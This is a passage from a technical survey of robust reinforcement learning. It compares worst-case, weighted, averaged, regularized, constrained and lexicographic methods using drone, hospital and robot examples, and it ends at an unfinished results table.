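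The team also simulated a whole hospital with a limited number of ICU beds. Small changes in the estimated parameters noticeably worsened mortality, length of stay and ICU occupancy, and the base and robust thresholds differed significantly. When the adversary could change the parameters for each level of illness independently, the results could be overly conservative, as in the patient problem above. When the changes were correlated, the simulations suggested that moving the riskiest patients to the ICU early could reduce deaths and shorten stays without filling many more beds there, even in the worst case.

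If the estimated model is right, the drawback of robustness here is the extra transfers. Grand-Clément and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which very aggressive transfers raised ICU occupancy significantly, and other studies link high occupancy to worse outcomes. Transferring the riskiest patients early therefore looks manageable, but a threshold low enough to send most patients to intensive care would probably worsen the outcomes it was meant to improve.

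### Training against a learned adversary

Basic robust value iteration needs a table of states. A walking robot's joint angles and speeds are continuous, so no table can list them all, and finding the exact worst case at every step is usually impractical. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) replaced that exact calculation with a second learner. Their method became an early standard for adversarial training with neural networks.

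The first learner, the protagonist, controls the robot. The second, the adversary, pushes on chosen parts of the robot's body, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper or the torso and feet of a two-legged runner. At every step the adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's. Training alternates between two phases:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and update the protagonist for a number of iterations, so that it learns to do the task despite the pushes.
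2. Hold the protagonist fixed and update the adversary, so that it finds pushes that lower the protagonist's new return.

If the adversary never changed, the protagonist could learn to cope with one pattern of pushes and nothing else. The adversaries learned sensible attacks. For example, with a pole balanced on a stationary cart, the adversary pushed the pole further in the direction it was already leaning.

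The largest force available to the adversary determines how hard the training is. At zero force, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the protagonist from doing the task. The protagonist then earns little reward whatever it tries, so it learns hardly anything about which behaviour is better. If the adversary learns poorly, however, the protagonist may do well against it without being robust, because the adversary never found the worst push available to it.

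The most surprising claim in the paper is that adversarial training raised return even without any disturbance. The researchers trained 50 policies per task with each method, starting from different random seeds. On four simulated robots, the average return without disturbance was higher for the policies that had trained against an adversary. The best single policies show a more mixed picture:

| Task | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Change |
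|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1000 | 1000 | 0% |
| Half-cheetah (two-legged runner) | 5093 | 5444 | +6.9% |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 | −1.1% |
| Hopper | 3614 | 3590 | −0.7% |
| Walker | 5418 | 5854 | +8.0% |

No policy can have a higher base return than $\pi_0$, so the gains on the half-cheetah and the walker mean that ordinary training had not found $\pi_0$. This fits Pinto and colleagues' remark that only a small fraction of training runs on the walker produced a stable gait. The pushes may have helped by forcing the robot to practise recovering from awkward positions. That is a real benefit, but a better ordinary learner might get the same base return without an adversary, and the comparison would then favour adversarial training less. On the swimmer and the hopper, the loss in base return was about 1% or less.

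### A pendulum whose motor sometimes reverses

A more recent experiment measures robustness at several distances from the base environment. In *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025, revised 2026) trained a controller to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. At every step the controller chooses to push left, push right or not push. With probability $p$ the motor pushes in the direction opposite to the one chosen, which is an altered action in the terms used earlier.

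In the base environment $p$ is 0.10. The researchers used a chi-square set with $\delta=0.25$, which contains every reversal rate up to exactly 0.25, since

$$\frac{(0.25-0.10)^2}{0.10\times 0.90}=0.25.$$

They first trained a controller in the ordinary way for 150,000 steps. They then copied it, continuing ordinary training on one copy and using two versions of robust training on the others. All the copies continued to collect data at the base reversal rate of 0.10, so the robust learners never trained at 0.25. To prepare them for that higher rate, robust training gave more weight to the bad outcomes that occurred at the base rate.

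The researchers repeated this with ten random seeds and tested each controller on 100 episodes at each reversal rate. At rates of 0 and 0.05, the robust and ordinary controllers differed little, so there was no clear sign that robust training reduced performance in milder conditions. The robust controllers' advantage grew from the base rate towards the edge of the set. At 0.25, the worst case, the two robust versions beat ordinary training by 129 and 125 points per episode, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 95 to 164 and 86 to 165.

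In another experiment in the same paper, a learner crosses a small grid next to a cliff, and its moves go in a random wrong direction with a base probability of 0.10. Here the ordinary learner did better than the robust one near the base rate. The robust learner took a route further from the cliff and came closer to the best possible robust performance as the error rate rose towards 0.19, the edge of its set. Keeping away from the cliff makes the route longer even when no move goes wrong. In the pendulum task, there seem to be ways to cope with reversals that barely reduce performance when reversals are less frequent.

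Reversals were common at the base rate of 0.10, so the learners saw many of them in training. If the base rate had been 0.001, the same $\delta$ would have covered rates only up to about 0.017, and covering 0.25 would have required a $\delta$ of about 62. If the base rate had been zero, no chi-square set of any size would have included a reversal. The pendulum experiment is therefore good evidence about common faults that become more common, but weaker evidence about dangers that almost never occur in the base environment.

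### The size of the set controls the balance

Each of these methods has a setting that limits the adversary: $\tau$ for the machine and the patient, $\delta$ for the pendulum, and the maximum force for the walking robots. These settings largely determine how much base return the policy loses, though none is in units of base return.

The base performance that a robust policy gives up can jump as the uncertainty set grows. At the drone's corner, the worst-case value of cutting is $98-14\sqrt{\delta}$, while going wide is always worth 90. For any $\delta$ below about 0.33, the robust policy cuts the corner and gives up nothing. Just above that, it goes wide and gives up 8 points. Similarly, in the patient problem, the factor-robust policy gave up nothing at $\tau=0.05$ but 7.08 at both $\tau=0.07$ and $\tau=0.09$. With the rectangular set for the machine, the amount given up rose more smoothly,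 from 0.72 to 2.19.

A designer who picks a single size for the uncertainty set, perhaps to match a statistical confidence level, doesn't know how much return the policy gives up in the base environment. The designer can find out by training policies with sets of several sizes and measuring each policy's return there. A set can also be too large to be useful. If it includes a hurricane that no drone survives, all policies tie in the worst case.

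### The price in training data

Robustness may also require more data. Shi and colleagues studied how many samples a learner needs for its worst-case return to be within some small $\eta$ of the best possible. All the samples come from a simulator of the base environment, which can produce a random next state for any state and action. The learner estimates the base probabilities by counting how often each next state occurs, then runs robust value iteration on a set around the estimate.

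For an ordinary problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of samples needed to get within $\eta$ of the best base return grows in proportion to

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\eta^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. For a robust problem with a total-variation set of radius $\sigma$, Shi and colleagues prove that it grows in proportion to

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\,\eta^2}.$$

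This is never more than in the ordinary case, and with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.05$ it is a fifth as large. The adversary can send the process to the worst state with probability $\sigma$ at every step, so being in a good state is an advantage for only about $1/\sigma$ steps. The gap in value between the best and worst states is then at most about 20 instead of about 100, and errors in the estimated probabilities do less harm. Learning is easier because the adversary makes the states closer in value, but we can't infer from this how much base return the resulting policy gives up.

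Chi-square sets can require many more samples. With a radius near 1, the number grows in proportion to $SA/((1-\gamma)^4\eta^2)$, which at $\gamma=0.99$ is about a hundred times the ordinary figure. For some other radii, Shi and colleagues' upper and lower bounds don't match, so the exact number remains unknown.

The amount of data needed also depends on whether the learner has a simulator. Mandal and colleagues' learner learns from one continuous run and can't request extra samples of a particular state. They prove that an amount of data proportional to $1/\eta^6$ is enough, where $\eta$ is now the error in the learned values $Q(s,a)$. Halving the error multiplies that amount by 64, compared with four in Shi and colleagues' setting. This is an upper limit for one algorithm, and a better algorithm might need far less data.

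The example of the drone cutting a corner shows one way a chi-square set can increase the need for data. Suppose the true probability of a crash from cutting the corner is one in 10,000. With $\delta=1$, the adversary can raise it to about 1%, a hundred times higher. But if the learner's samples contain no crash, it estimates that probability as zero, and the adversary can't raise it. After 10,000 samples of cutting the corner, there is still a 37% chance that the learner has never seen a crash.

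## Weighting base return against worst-case return

Xu and Mannor replace the max-min objective with one that includes both returns, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\max_\pi\ \lambda B(\pi)+(1-\lambda)W(\pi).$$

At $\lambda=1$ this is ordinary training for the base environment, and at $\lambda=0$ it is worst-case training. In between, giving up one point of base return raises the score only if worst-case return rises by more than $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ points, which is one point at $\lambda=0.5$ and nine at $\lambda=0.9$.

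Few designers could choose the right weight $\lambda$ before seeing the available trade-offs. Xu and Mannor therefore compute the best policies for every $\lambda$, so that the designer can see the whole frontier before choosing. Their method works when the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are uncertain, as when an operator knows how fast a machine wears out but not what it will cost to run.

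### Why sweeping the weight finds the whole frontier

If a policy has the highest score for some $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, it must lie on the Pareto frontier, because any policy that dominated it would score higher. The converse, that every policy on the frontier has the highest score for some $\lambda$, requires a geometric argument.

Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. These numbers satisfy a balance equation for every state $s'$:

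$$\sum_a x(s',a)=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P_0(s,a,s')\,x(s,a),$$

where $\mu(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$. Visits to a state equal starts there plus discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Any non-negative solution also corresponds to a policy, which picks each action in proportion to its $x(s,a)$.

The expected return is the sum of $r(s,a)\,x(s,a)$ over all states and actions, so base return is linear in $x$. Worst-case return is the minimum of many such linear functions, one for each possible set of rewards, so blending two policies' $x$ values gives a worst-case return at least as high as the same blend of their worst-case returns. The set of base and worst-case return pairs that some policy can reach or exceed is therefore convex, and at each point of its frontier a straight line touches the set without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the $\lambda$ for which the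 policy at that point is best.

Grand-Clément proves a similar result for a finite list of models with the same transition probabilities, treating the return in each model as a separate objective. The achievable returns then form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of the returns for some strictly positive weights.

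### Finding every solution in one pass

Xu and Mannor describe the possible rewards in each state by linear inequalities, $C_s r_s\ge d_s$. Finding the worst rewards for a given policy is then a linear program, the problem of minimizing or maximizing a linear function under linear constraints. A standard result called duality turns this minimization into a maximization over extra variables $y_s$ with the same optimal value. The designer's maximization and the adversary's minimization merge into one program:

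$$\max_{x,y}\ \lambda\sum_{s,a}r_0(s,a)\,x(s,a)+(1-\lambda)\sum_s d_s^\top y_s,$$

subject to the balance equations, $C_s^\top y_s=x_s$, and non-negative $x$ and $y$. Here $r_0$ stands for the base rewards and $x_s$ for the list of $x(s,a)$ in state $s$.

The weight $\lambda$ appears only in the objective, so changing it does not change the set of allowed solutions. That set has finitely many corners, and at least one of them is optimal for each $\lambda$. The algorithm starts at the best corner for $\lambda=0$, choosing the one with the highest base return if several tie. It then finds the $\lambda$ at which a neighbouring corner becomes equally good, moves there, and repeats until no move can raise the base return further. In theory, the number of moves can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but Xu and Mannor say the method works well in practice.

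They tried it on a machine that wears out in stages. At each stage an operator either replaces the machine at a known cost or keeps running it, which may wear it further. The running cost can lie anywhere in an interval around its base value, and the interval widens with wear. With intervals, the worst case is always the top end, so if $c_h$ is the base cost at wear level $h$ and $\delta_h$ the possible excess, the weighted problem is an ordinary one with running cost

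$$\lambda c_h+(1-\lambda)(c_h+\delta_h)=c_h+(1-\lambda)\,\delta_h.$$

A lower $\lambda$ adds most to the cost of running a badly worn machine, which favours earlier replacement.

From the least to the most cautious policy on the frontier, base cost rises about 12%, from 16.79 to 18.76, and worst-case cost falls about 12%, from 29.28 to 25.68. These two policies score equally at $\lambda\approx0.65$. If the frontier bends toward lower costs between them, some intermediate policy scores better than both at that weight.

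Xu and Mannor also tested each policy on 300 random draws of the running costs. Policies found with $\lambda$ near 1 did well on average cost but worse on measures that give extra weight to the most expensive runs. The base costs in this test were the true averages, so a risk-averse operator could benefit from a lower $\lambda$ even though the base model was right.

### Uncertain transitions make the best policy depend on history

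The method fails if the transition probabilities are uncertain too, and Xu and Mannor show why with a small example. A run enters branch A or branch B with probability 0.5 each. Branch B leads to a junction with two actions. Branch A leads to a reward of 10 in the base environment but to the same junction in the worst case. At the junction, the safe action earns 5 in any model, while the risky one earns 8 in the base environment and 4 in the worst case.

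With $\lambda=0.5$, the best action at the junction depends on which branch the run came from, even though the state is the same. If it came from branch B, the safe action scores 5 and the risky one scores $0.5\times8+0.5\times4=6$, so the risky action is better. If it came from branch A, the choice cannot affect base return, because branch A never leads to the junction in the base environment. Only the worst case matters then, and the safe action is better because it earns 5 while the risky one earns 4.

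| Policy at the junction | Base return | Worst-case return | Score at $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| Always risky | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Safe after A, risky after B | 9 | 4.5 | 6.75 |

A policy that chooses at random without remembering the branch can't exceed 6.5. Remembering the branch raises the worst-case return half a point above that of the always-risky policy, without lowering base return.

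One can read $\lambda$ as a prior probability that the base model is true. If $P'$ is the worst-case model, the weight that the base model deserves after a history $h$ is

$$\lambda_h=\frac{\lambda P_0(h)}{\lambda P_0(h)+(1-\lambda)P'(h)},$$

where $P_0(h)$ and $P'(h)$ are the probabilities of that history's transitions in the two models. At the junction, $\lambda_h$ is 0 after branch A and 0.5 after branch B. Value iteration needs a single value for each state, but here the value also depends on $\lambda_h$, which may differ after every history. A run with two possible observations per step has over a million histories after 20 steps. Grand-Clément notes that even an equal weighting of two known models is NP-hard when their transition probabilities differ.

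For uncertain transitions, Scheftelowitsch and Hashemi treat worst, average and best performance as three objectives and compute the Pareto-optimal policies among deterministic ones, so the weights can be chosen afterwards.

### The drone jumps from slow to fast

The delivery drone commits to one speed at take-off and flies fast with probability $q$, so its history cannot help it. The weighted score is

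$$\lambda(8+2q)+(1-\lambda)(6-506q)=6+2\lambda+q\,(508\lambda-506).$$

The sign of the last bracket determines the best policy, which is always to fly slowly when $\lambda$ is below $506/508\approx0.996$ and always to fly fast when it is above. Mixtures are optimal only at the threshold, where all policies tie. An engineer who tries 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 therefore gets the same slow drone every time, and gets the fast one at 0.999.

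The score is also the average return if a gust occurs with probability $1-\lambda$, so the threshold corresponds to a gust on about 0.4% of flights. If gusts actually occur on one flight in 10,000, weighting by frequency gives $\lambda=0.9999$, which selects the fast drone. To select the slow drone, the engineers must weight the gust at about 40 times its real frequency. This might be justified, for instance if a penalty of 500 understates the harm of a crash. Raising the penalty about fortyfold instead would have the same effect and make that judgement easier to see.

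The jump disappears if the drone also has the third option from earlier, flying fast but further from the walls, which gives a return of 9.8 in calm air and 5 in the gust. That option is best for every $\lambda$ from about 0.36 to 0.9996, so the engineers hardly need to tune the weight.

A weighted sum can also miss a sensible compromise. Suppose a medium speed earns 9 in calm air and −260 in the gust. Neither the fast nor the slow policy dominates it, but no $\lambda$ selects it, because choosing fast or slow with equal probability averages 9 and −247. A company that won't let its drones choose their speed at random might still want the medium speed. It could find that policy by limiting the loss in base return, but not by adjusting the weight.

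The right $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the rewards, so a published weight is hard to interpret without the returns it produced. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports these returns for a weight on the variance of return, though its figures measure risk aversion rather than robustness. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.3 lowered the mean return from 8.96 to 6.66 and raised the 10th-percentile return from −1.21 to 2.42. The learned policies reached 94% to 96% of the highest mean return available at their variance, so most of the fall in mean return came from the trade-off rather than poor training.

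### Letting an adversary take over some actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, use a weight that applies at every step. With probability $1-\alpha$ the machine carries out the policy's action, and with probability $\alpha$ it carries out the worst action that an adversary can find. In terms of the worst-case values $Q(s,a)$, the value of a state becomes

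$$V(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a)+\alpha\min_a Q(s,a).$$

Suppose that a drone near a wall could earn 100 with its best action and 0 with its worst, while in open air it could earn 95 with its best and 80 with its worst. With a weight of $\alpha=0.1$ on the worst action, the position near the wall is worth 90 and the open position 93.5, so the drone keeps away from the wall. Below $\alpha\approx0.06$, the position near the wall is worth more.

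Tessler and colleagues prove that this is a special case of a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set, so it stays tractable, and that some optimal policy uses neither memory nor randomness. The designer only has to choose $\alpha$, not a whole set of models. But unlike $1-\lambda$, $\alpha$ applies at every step, so even a small value can mean a very disturbed run. At $\alpha=0.1$, only about one run in 38,000 completes 100 steps without a takeover.

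In a second version, the machine blends the agent's action $a$ with the adversary's action $\bar a$ and carries out $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$. This resembles a constant force, such as extra weight on a robot, whereas takeovers resemble sudden pushes. On a simulated one-legged hopper with altered mass, takeovers worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15, but the effect of $\alpha$ on the blended version was erratic. The researchers used $\alpha=0.1$ for both versions on other simulated robots without retuning it.

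On most of these tasks, both versions earned more than ordinary training even without disturbances, so ordinary training had fallen short of the best base return, as it had with Pinto and colleagues' walking robots. In a further test, the researchers let the policy act without interference while collecting data but still trained it to withstand the adversary. The blended version kept most of its advantage, while the takeover version needed the interference to get its full gain. Takeovers therefore probably helped partly by pushing the learner into situations it would not otherwise have explored.

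On a pole-balancing task, however, the takeover version did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have been too strong for the task, or that settings chosen on the hopper did not suit pole balancing.

### Averaging over models

Another way to soften worst-case training is to average over the uncertainty set. Derman, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, choose a probability distribution $\omega$ over the models and maximize

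$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\omega}\big[R(\pi,P)\big],$$

although they measure return as average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. Putting all of $\omega$ on the base model gives ordinary training, and moving it towards harmful models gives more cautious policies.

One way to keep the problem tractable is to draw the model separately for each state and train on a single model with the average transition probabilities. This is exact if conditions change independently at every step, but if they persist, the return in the averaged model differs from the average return across the models. Suppose half of all flights are windy, and a drone gets past each of ten corners with probability 0.9 in wind and always in calm air. It completes about 67% of flights, but only about 60% in the averaged model, where it gets past each corner with probability 0.95. The averaged model also removes any benefit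 from remembering whether the last corner was windy.

Derman and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart with five possible pole lengths and swinging up a pendulum with ten possible masses. On the cart, the soft-robust policy did better than the worst-case policy near the base length and better than the ordinary policy with longer poles. Changing $\omega$ moved its behaviour towards one or the other. On the pendulum, its performance was also between theirs, but returns varied so much that the researchers scored each policy by its best 200-episode average. That measure hides bad episodes, so it is weak evidence about safety.

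The term "soft-robust" means different things in different papers, as *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) warns. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses it for methods that guarantee a chosen quantile of the return across models.

### Penalties that amount to robustness

The worst-case value of cutting the drone's corner, $98-14\sqrt\delta$, was the base value minus a penalty, and the size of the uncertainty set determined the penalty's weight. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) shows that this relationship holds much more generally. Adding a penalty to an objective is called regularization, and many learning algorithms already do it to make training more stable.

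When rewards are uncertain, the adversary can change the rewards of the actions in each state by amounts $e(a)$ whose Euclidean length is at most $\rho_r$. This changes the expected reward by $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,e(a)$, which in the worst case is a penalty of $\rho_r\|\pi_s\|$, where $\|\pi_s\|$ is the Euclidean length of the vector of action probabilities. This length is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and about 0.71 for one that divides its choices evenly between two. Spreading choices over several actions therefore lowers the penalty, because the adversary must spread its changes too.

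If the adversary can also change the transition probabilities in each state by a total length of at most $\rho_P$, the worst-case value of a policy satisfies

$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r_0(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_0(s,a,s')V(s')\Big]-\|\pi_s\|\big(\rho_r+\gamma\rho_P\|V\|\big).$$

The penalty now depends on the values of the states as well as on the policy, hence the term "twice regularized". A penalty on the policy alone covers only uncertain rewards, so an algorithm that uses one is already robust to some changes in reward, but this result does not show that it is robust to a gust of wind.

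The formula takes much less computation because it doesn't require searching for the worst model at each step. On a 25-square maze, evaluating one policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with the usual robust method, and both gave the same values.

The calculation is guaranteed to converge only for small sets. With 25 states and $\gamma=0.99$, $\rho_P$ must be below about 0.002, which is far too small to cover storms. The set is also somewhat unrealistic, since the changed probabilities need not sum to 1. The calculation therefore penalizes the policy even where all next states are equally good, so no real change in the probabilities could do harm.

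For corrupted observations, researchers often penalize a policy for changing its actions when its observation changes slightly. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the loss from corrupted observations is at most

$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

times the average change in the action probabilities, measured by total variation, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the multiplier is 20,000, although no policy can lose more than 200. The bound is thus informative only if the average change is below one percentage point. It justifies the form of the penalty but is too loose to determine its weight, which researchers usually find by trial and error, though an algorithm can also adjust it during training.

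### Entropy and the distance from danger

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the available actions. Many algorithms add an entropy bonus to the reward, mainly to encourage exploration. The weight on this bonus is called the temperature. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) find in *Viability of Future Actions* that the temperature can also control robustness when the environment has states that the policy must avoid.

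A simple example is a grid with a fenced cliff. Most squares allow four moves, so the policy's entropy there can reach $\ln 4\approx1.39$, but a square next to the cliff allows only three, which limits entropy to $\ln 3\approx1.10$. A policy rewarded for entropy therefore keeps away from the edge. Raising the temperature, which is the weight on entropy, moves the policy's usual path further from the cliff and makes the trip longer. At a very high temperature, the policy may never reach the goal.

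The researchers then trained a pendulum controller. The pendulum starts upright, and the controller earns more reward as it leans towards 40 degrees, but the motor is too weak to hold it at that angle, and the run fails if it leans past 90 degrees. At higher temperatures the controller kept the pendulum closer to upright, so its undisturbed return fell. The table gives the share of test runs that avoided failure when the researchers added random noise to the motor commands. They trained the controller without this noise, and in the tests it always took its most likely action.

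| Temperature | Noise 0.6 | Noise 1.0 | Noise 1.4 | Noise 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 96% | 46% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 61% |

Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.2 produced most of the improvement at moderate noise. An engineer who expected noise of about 1.0 would have little reason to raise the temperature above 0.2, since the return keeps falling.

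On the one-legged hopper, undisturbed return also fell as the temperature rose, and the robot learned a slower, shorter gait. At a noise level of 0.5, the share of runs without failure rose from 31% at a temperature of 0.1 to 92% at 0.8, though results varied widely between training runs. At high temperatures, some hoppers learned to stand still. They collected the reward for staying upright, and the robustness test counted them as successes because it measured only whether they avoided failure.

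A higher temperature is not always safer. The cliff in the first example had a fence, but in most tasks only a penalty keeps the policy away from failure. In an unfenced version of the grid, the policy could keep collecting the entropy bonus after falling off. At a high enough temperature, this bonus outweighed any fixed penalty, so the penalty had to rise with the temperature to keep the policy safe.

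## Constraints and priorities that protect base performance

A company willing to lose at most half a point on calm days can state that limit directly as a constraint. It could not have translated the limit into a value of the weight $\lambda$, because engineers cannot tell from a weight how much base return they will lose. The delivery drone, for example, switched from slow to fast at a single weight.

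### Three constraints on the same two returns

The company can put a floor $b$ under base return and ask for the most robust policy that respects it:

$$\max_\pi\ W(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad B(\pi)\ge b.$$

It can put a floor $w$ under worst-case return instead:

$$\max_\pi\ B(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad W(\pi)\ge w.$$

Or it can cap the gap between the two returns at some limit $\Delta$:

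$$\max_\pi\ B(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad B(\pi)-W(\pi)\le\Delta.$$

The drone flies fast with probability $q$ and earns $8+2q$ in calm air and $6-506q$ in the gust. A base floor of 9.5 requires $q\ge0.75$. Since flying fast less often is safer, the best choice is $q=0.75$, which gives a gust return of −373.5. A gust floor of −50 instead limits $q$ to at most $56/506$, or about 0.11, so the base return is at most 8.22.

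Each floor sets a minimum for only one of the two returns. With the base floor, the company will lose no more than 0.5 points on calm days, but its drones crash in three gusts out of four. The safety possible under a base floor depends on the other policies available. With the third option from earlier, flying fast but further from the walls, the same floor of 9.5 would allow a gust return of about 5.2.

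If the company forbids random speeds, a base floor of 9 picks out the medium speed from the last section, which no weight selects.

The gust floor of −50 looks safer than it is because it applies to an average. About 89% of the flights that meet a gust are slow and earn 6, while the other 11% are fast, crash and earn −500. If a crash could kill someone, the company probably cares about the 11%, not the average.

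Another weakness of capping the gap is that a policy can meet the cap by doing worse in calm air. Flying slowly earns 8 in calm air and 6 in the gust, so its gap is 2. Leaving the drone on the ground earns 0 in all weather, so its gap is 0. With a cap of 1, the best the company can do is to fly slowly half the time and leave the drone on the ground the other half, which earns 4 in calm air and 3 in the gust. The cap therefore forces the company to choose a policy that does worse in both conditions than always flying slowly.

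### Training with a Lagrange multiplier

Engineers usually train neural networks under a constraint by turning the constraint into a penalty whose weight changes during training. This weight is the Lagrange multiplier, written $\kappa$ here. With a floor $w$ under worst-case return, training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its base return and its worst-case return.
2. Hold $\kappa$ fixed and change the policy a little in the direction that raises $B(\pi)+\kappa W(\pi)$.
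3. Update the multiplier by $\kappa\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \kappa+\nu\,(w-W(\pi))\}$, where $\nu$ is a small step size.

If worst-case return is below the floor, the third step raises $\kappa$, and the next policy update puts more emphasis on robustness. If worst-case return is above the floor, the third step lowers $\kappa$, possibly to zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. For any fixed $\kappa$, the second step is the weighted objective of the last section with $\lambda=1/(1+\kappa)$, so this method in effect searches for the weight that just satisfies the constraint.

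In the drone example, training can end on the wrong policy. With a gust floor of −50, the score in the second step rises with $q$ when $\kappa$ is below $2/506\approx0.004$ and falls with $q$ above that. Suppose each round finds the best policy for the current $\kappa$. The drone then flies fast, misses the floor by 450 points, and $\kappa$ jumps up. Next it flies slowly, clears the floor by 56 points, and $\kappa$ drifts down until the drone flies fast again. In the long run it flies fast in about 11% of rounds, which is the right proportion, but when training stops, the company is left with a drone that either always flies fast or always flies slowly.

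Real training changes the policy gradually, so the policy tends to swing back and forth instead of jumping. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets the policy violate its constraint. A common remedy, borrowed from the controllers that keep a room at a set temperature, makes the multiplier depend on past violations, the size of the current violation, and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further by estimating the combined effect of everything that disturbs the cost and compensating for it. This reduced oscillation in simulation but has not yet been tested on real robots.

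The multiplier can also jump. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that an ordinary linear objective gives an all-or-nothing response when the policy is fixed and the multiplier is solved for exactly, even with an entropy bonus added to the policy. Their method avoids the jump by solving a small search problem for the multiplier, and it met the limit on average cost in all six test settings.

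Even if the multiplier converges, the resulting policy may be wrong. The method is sure to find the constrained optimum only if the problem has strong duality, meaning that with the right multiplier, the best penalized score equals the best return that the constraint allows. Ordinary constrained problems in a single environment have this property under mild conditions, because both returns are linear in the visit counts $x(s,a)$ from the last section. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, explain that strong duality fails once the constraint must hold for every model in an uncertainty set, so the standard guarantees no longer apply.

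They also show that a policy that uses only the current state can be suboptimal, even with a rectangular set. In their example, a run passes through one of two states with probability 0.5 each. One state gives a point of reward and the other gives a point of "utility", a separate score that the designer requires to be at least 1. Both lead to a final state, where the policy picks one more point of either kind. A policy that also uses the first state can pick whichever kind is missing, so every run ends with one of each.

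A policy without memory must pick utility with some fixed probability. If the adversary can shift the first branch by five percentage points, the policy must pick utility 55% of the time to keep its worst-case utility at 1. The adversary can then choose a different model that lowers the reward to $0.45+0.45=0.9$. Ganguly and Ghosh solve this by adding one number to the state, which is how much utility the policy still needs to reach the floor. The policy does not have to remember anything else about the run. Their algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to $SAH^5/\eta^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps in a run and $\eta$ is the allowed error in both the reward and the constraint. They note that this matches the best known result for robust problems without a constraint.

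### Base return first, robustness second

A designer can also rank the objectives lexicographically, which means maximizing the first reward, then maximizing the second among the policies that are best for the first, and so on. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed algorithms for this in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* and proved that the algorithms converge to policies that are optimal under this ranking. *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* later presented the first such algorithm with a proven limit on regret, the return a learner loses while still learning.

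Applying this order strictly would not help the drone, because only one policy is best in calm air and robustness would never affect the choice. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, by Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, therefore adds a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The method accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best base return and looks among these for the one that loses the least when noise corrupts its observations. The designer chooses $\varepsilon$ as the most base return to give up for robustness, which sets a base floor of $b=B(\pi_0)-\varepsilon$. The method minimizes a gap, but the floor stops it from doing so by lowering base return below $b$.

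The designers may not know what noise the sensors will have. Jarne Ornia and colleagues start from the fact that a policy that ignores its observations is immune to any sensor fault. Such a policy can still perform badly. For example, a drone that holds the same motor setting whatever its sensors show would soon crash. During training, the method takes the true state $s$, draws a noisy version $\tilde s$, and reduces the difference between $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ and $\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)$. If the noise can eventually lead from any observation to any other, as Gaussian noise can, then only policies that ignore their observations bring this difference to zero. Training therefore moves the policy towards behaviour that is robust to every kind of noise, while a multiplier shifts it back towards higher base return whenever that return falls below the floor.

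The paper proves that the method converges to a policy whose base return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, assuming that the underlying learning algorithm converges and that every policy visits every state. If that algorithm reaches only a local optimum, the guarantee is relative to that optimum, so a robot that has learned a poor gait may be guaranteed only a return close to that gait's. The method has no comparable guarantee of robustness, because the policies within $\varepsilon$ of the best may all be fragile.

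The experiments used three small grid worlds, two where the agent must avoid lava and one where it must avoid moving obstacles. The researchers set the tolerance to deviate as little as possible from the best base return. The table compares ordinary PPO training, a standard learning algorithm, with the lexicographic version trained on uniform noise. The last column shows SA-PPO, which penalizes the largest change in behaviour that a small change in the observation can cause. Each figure comes from the median of ten trained agents.

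| Task and test condition | PPO | Lexicographic PPO | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
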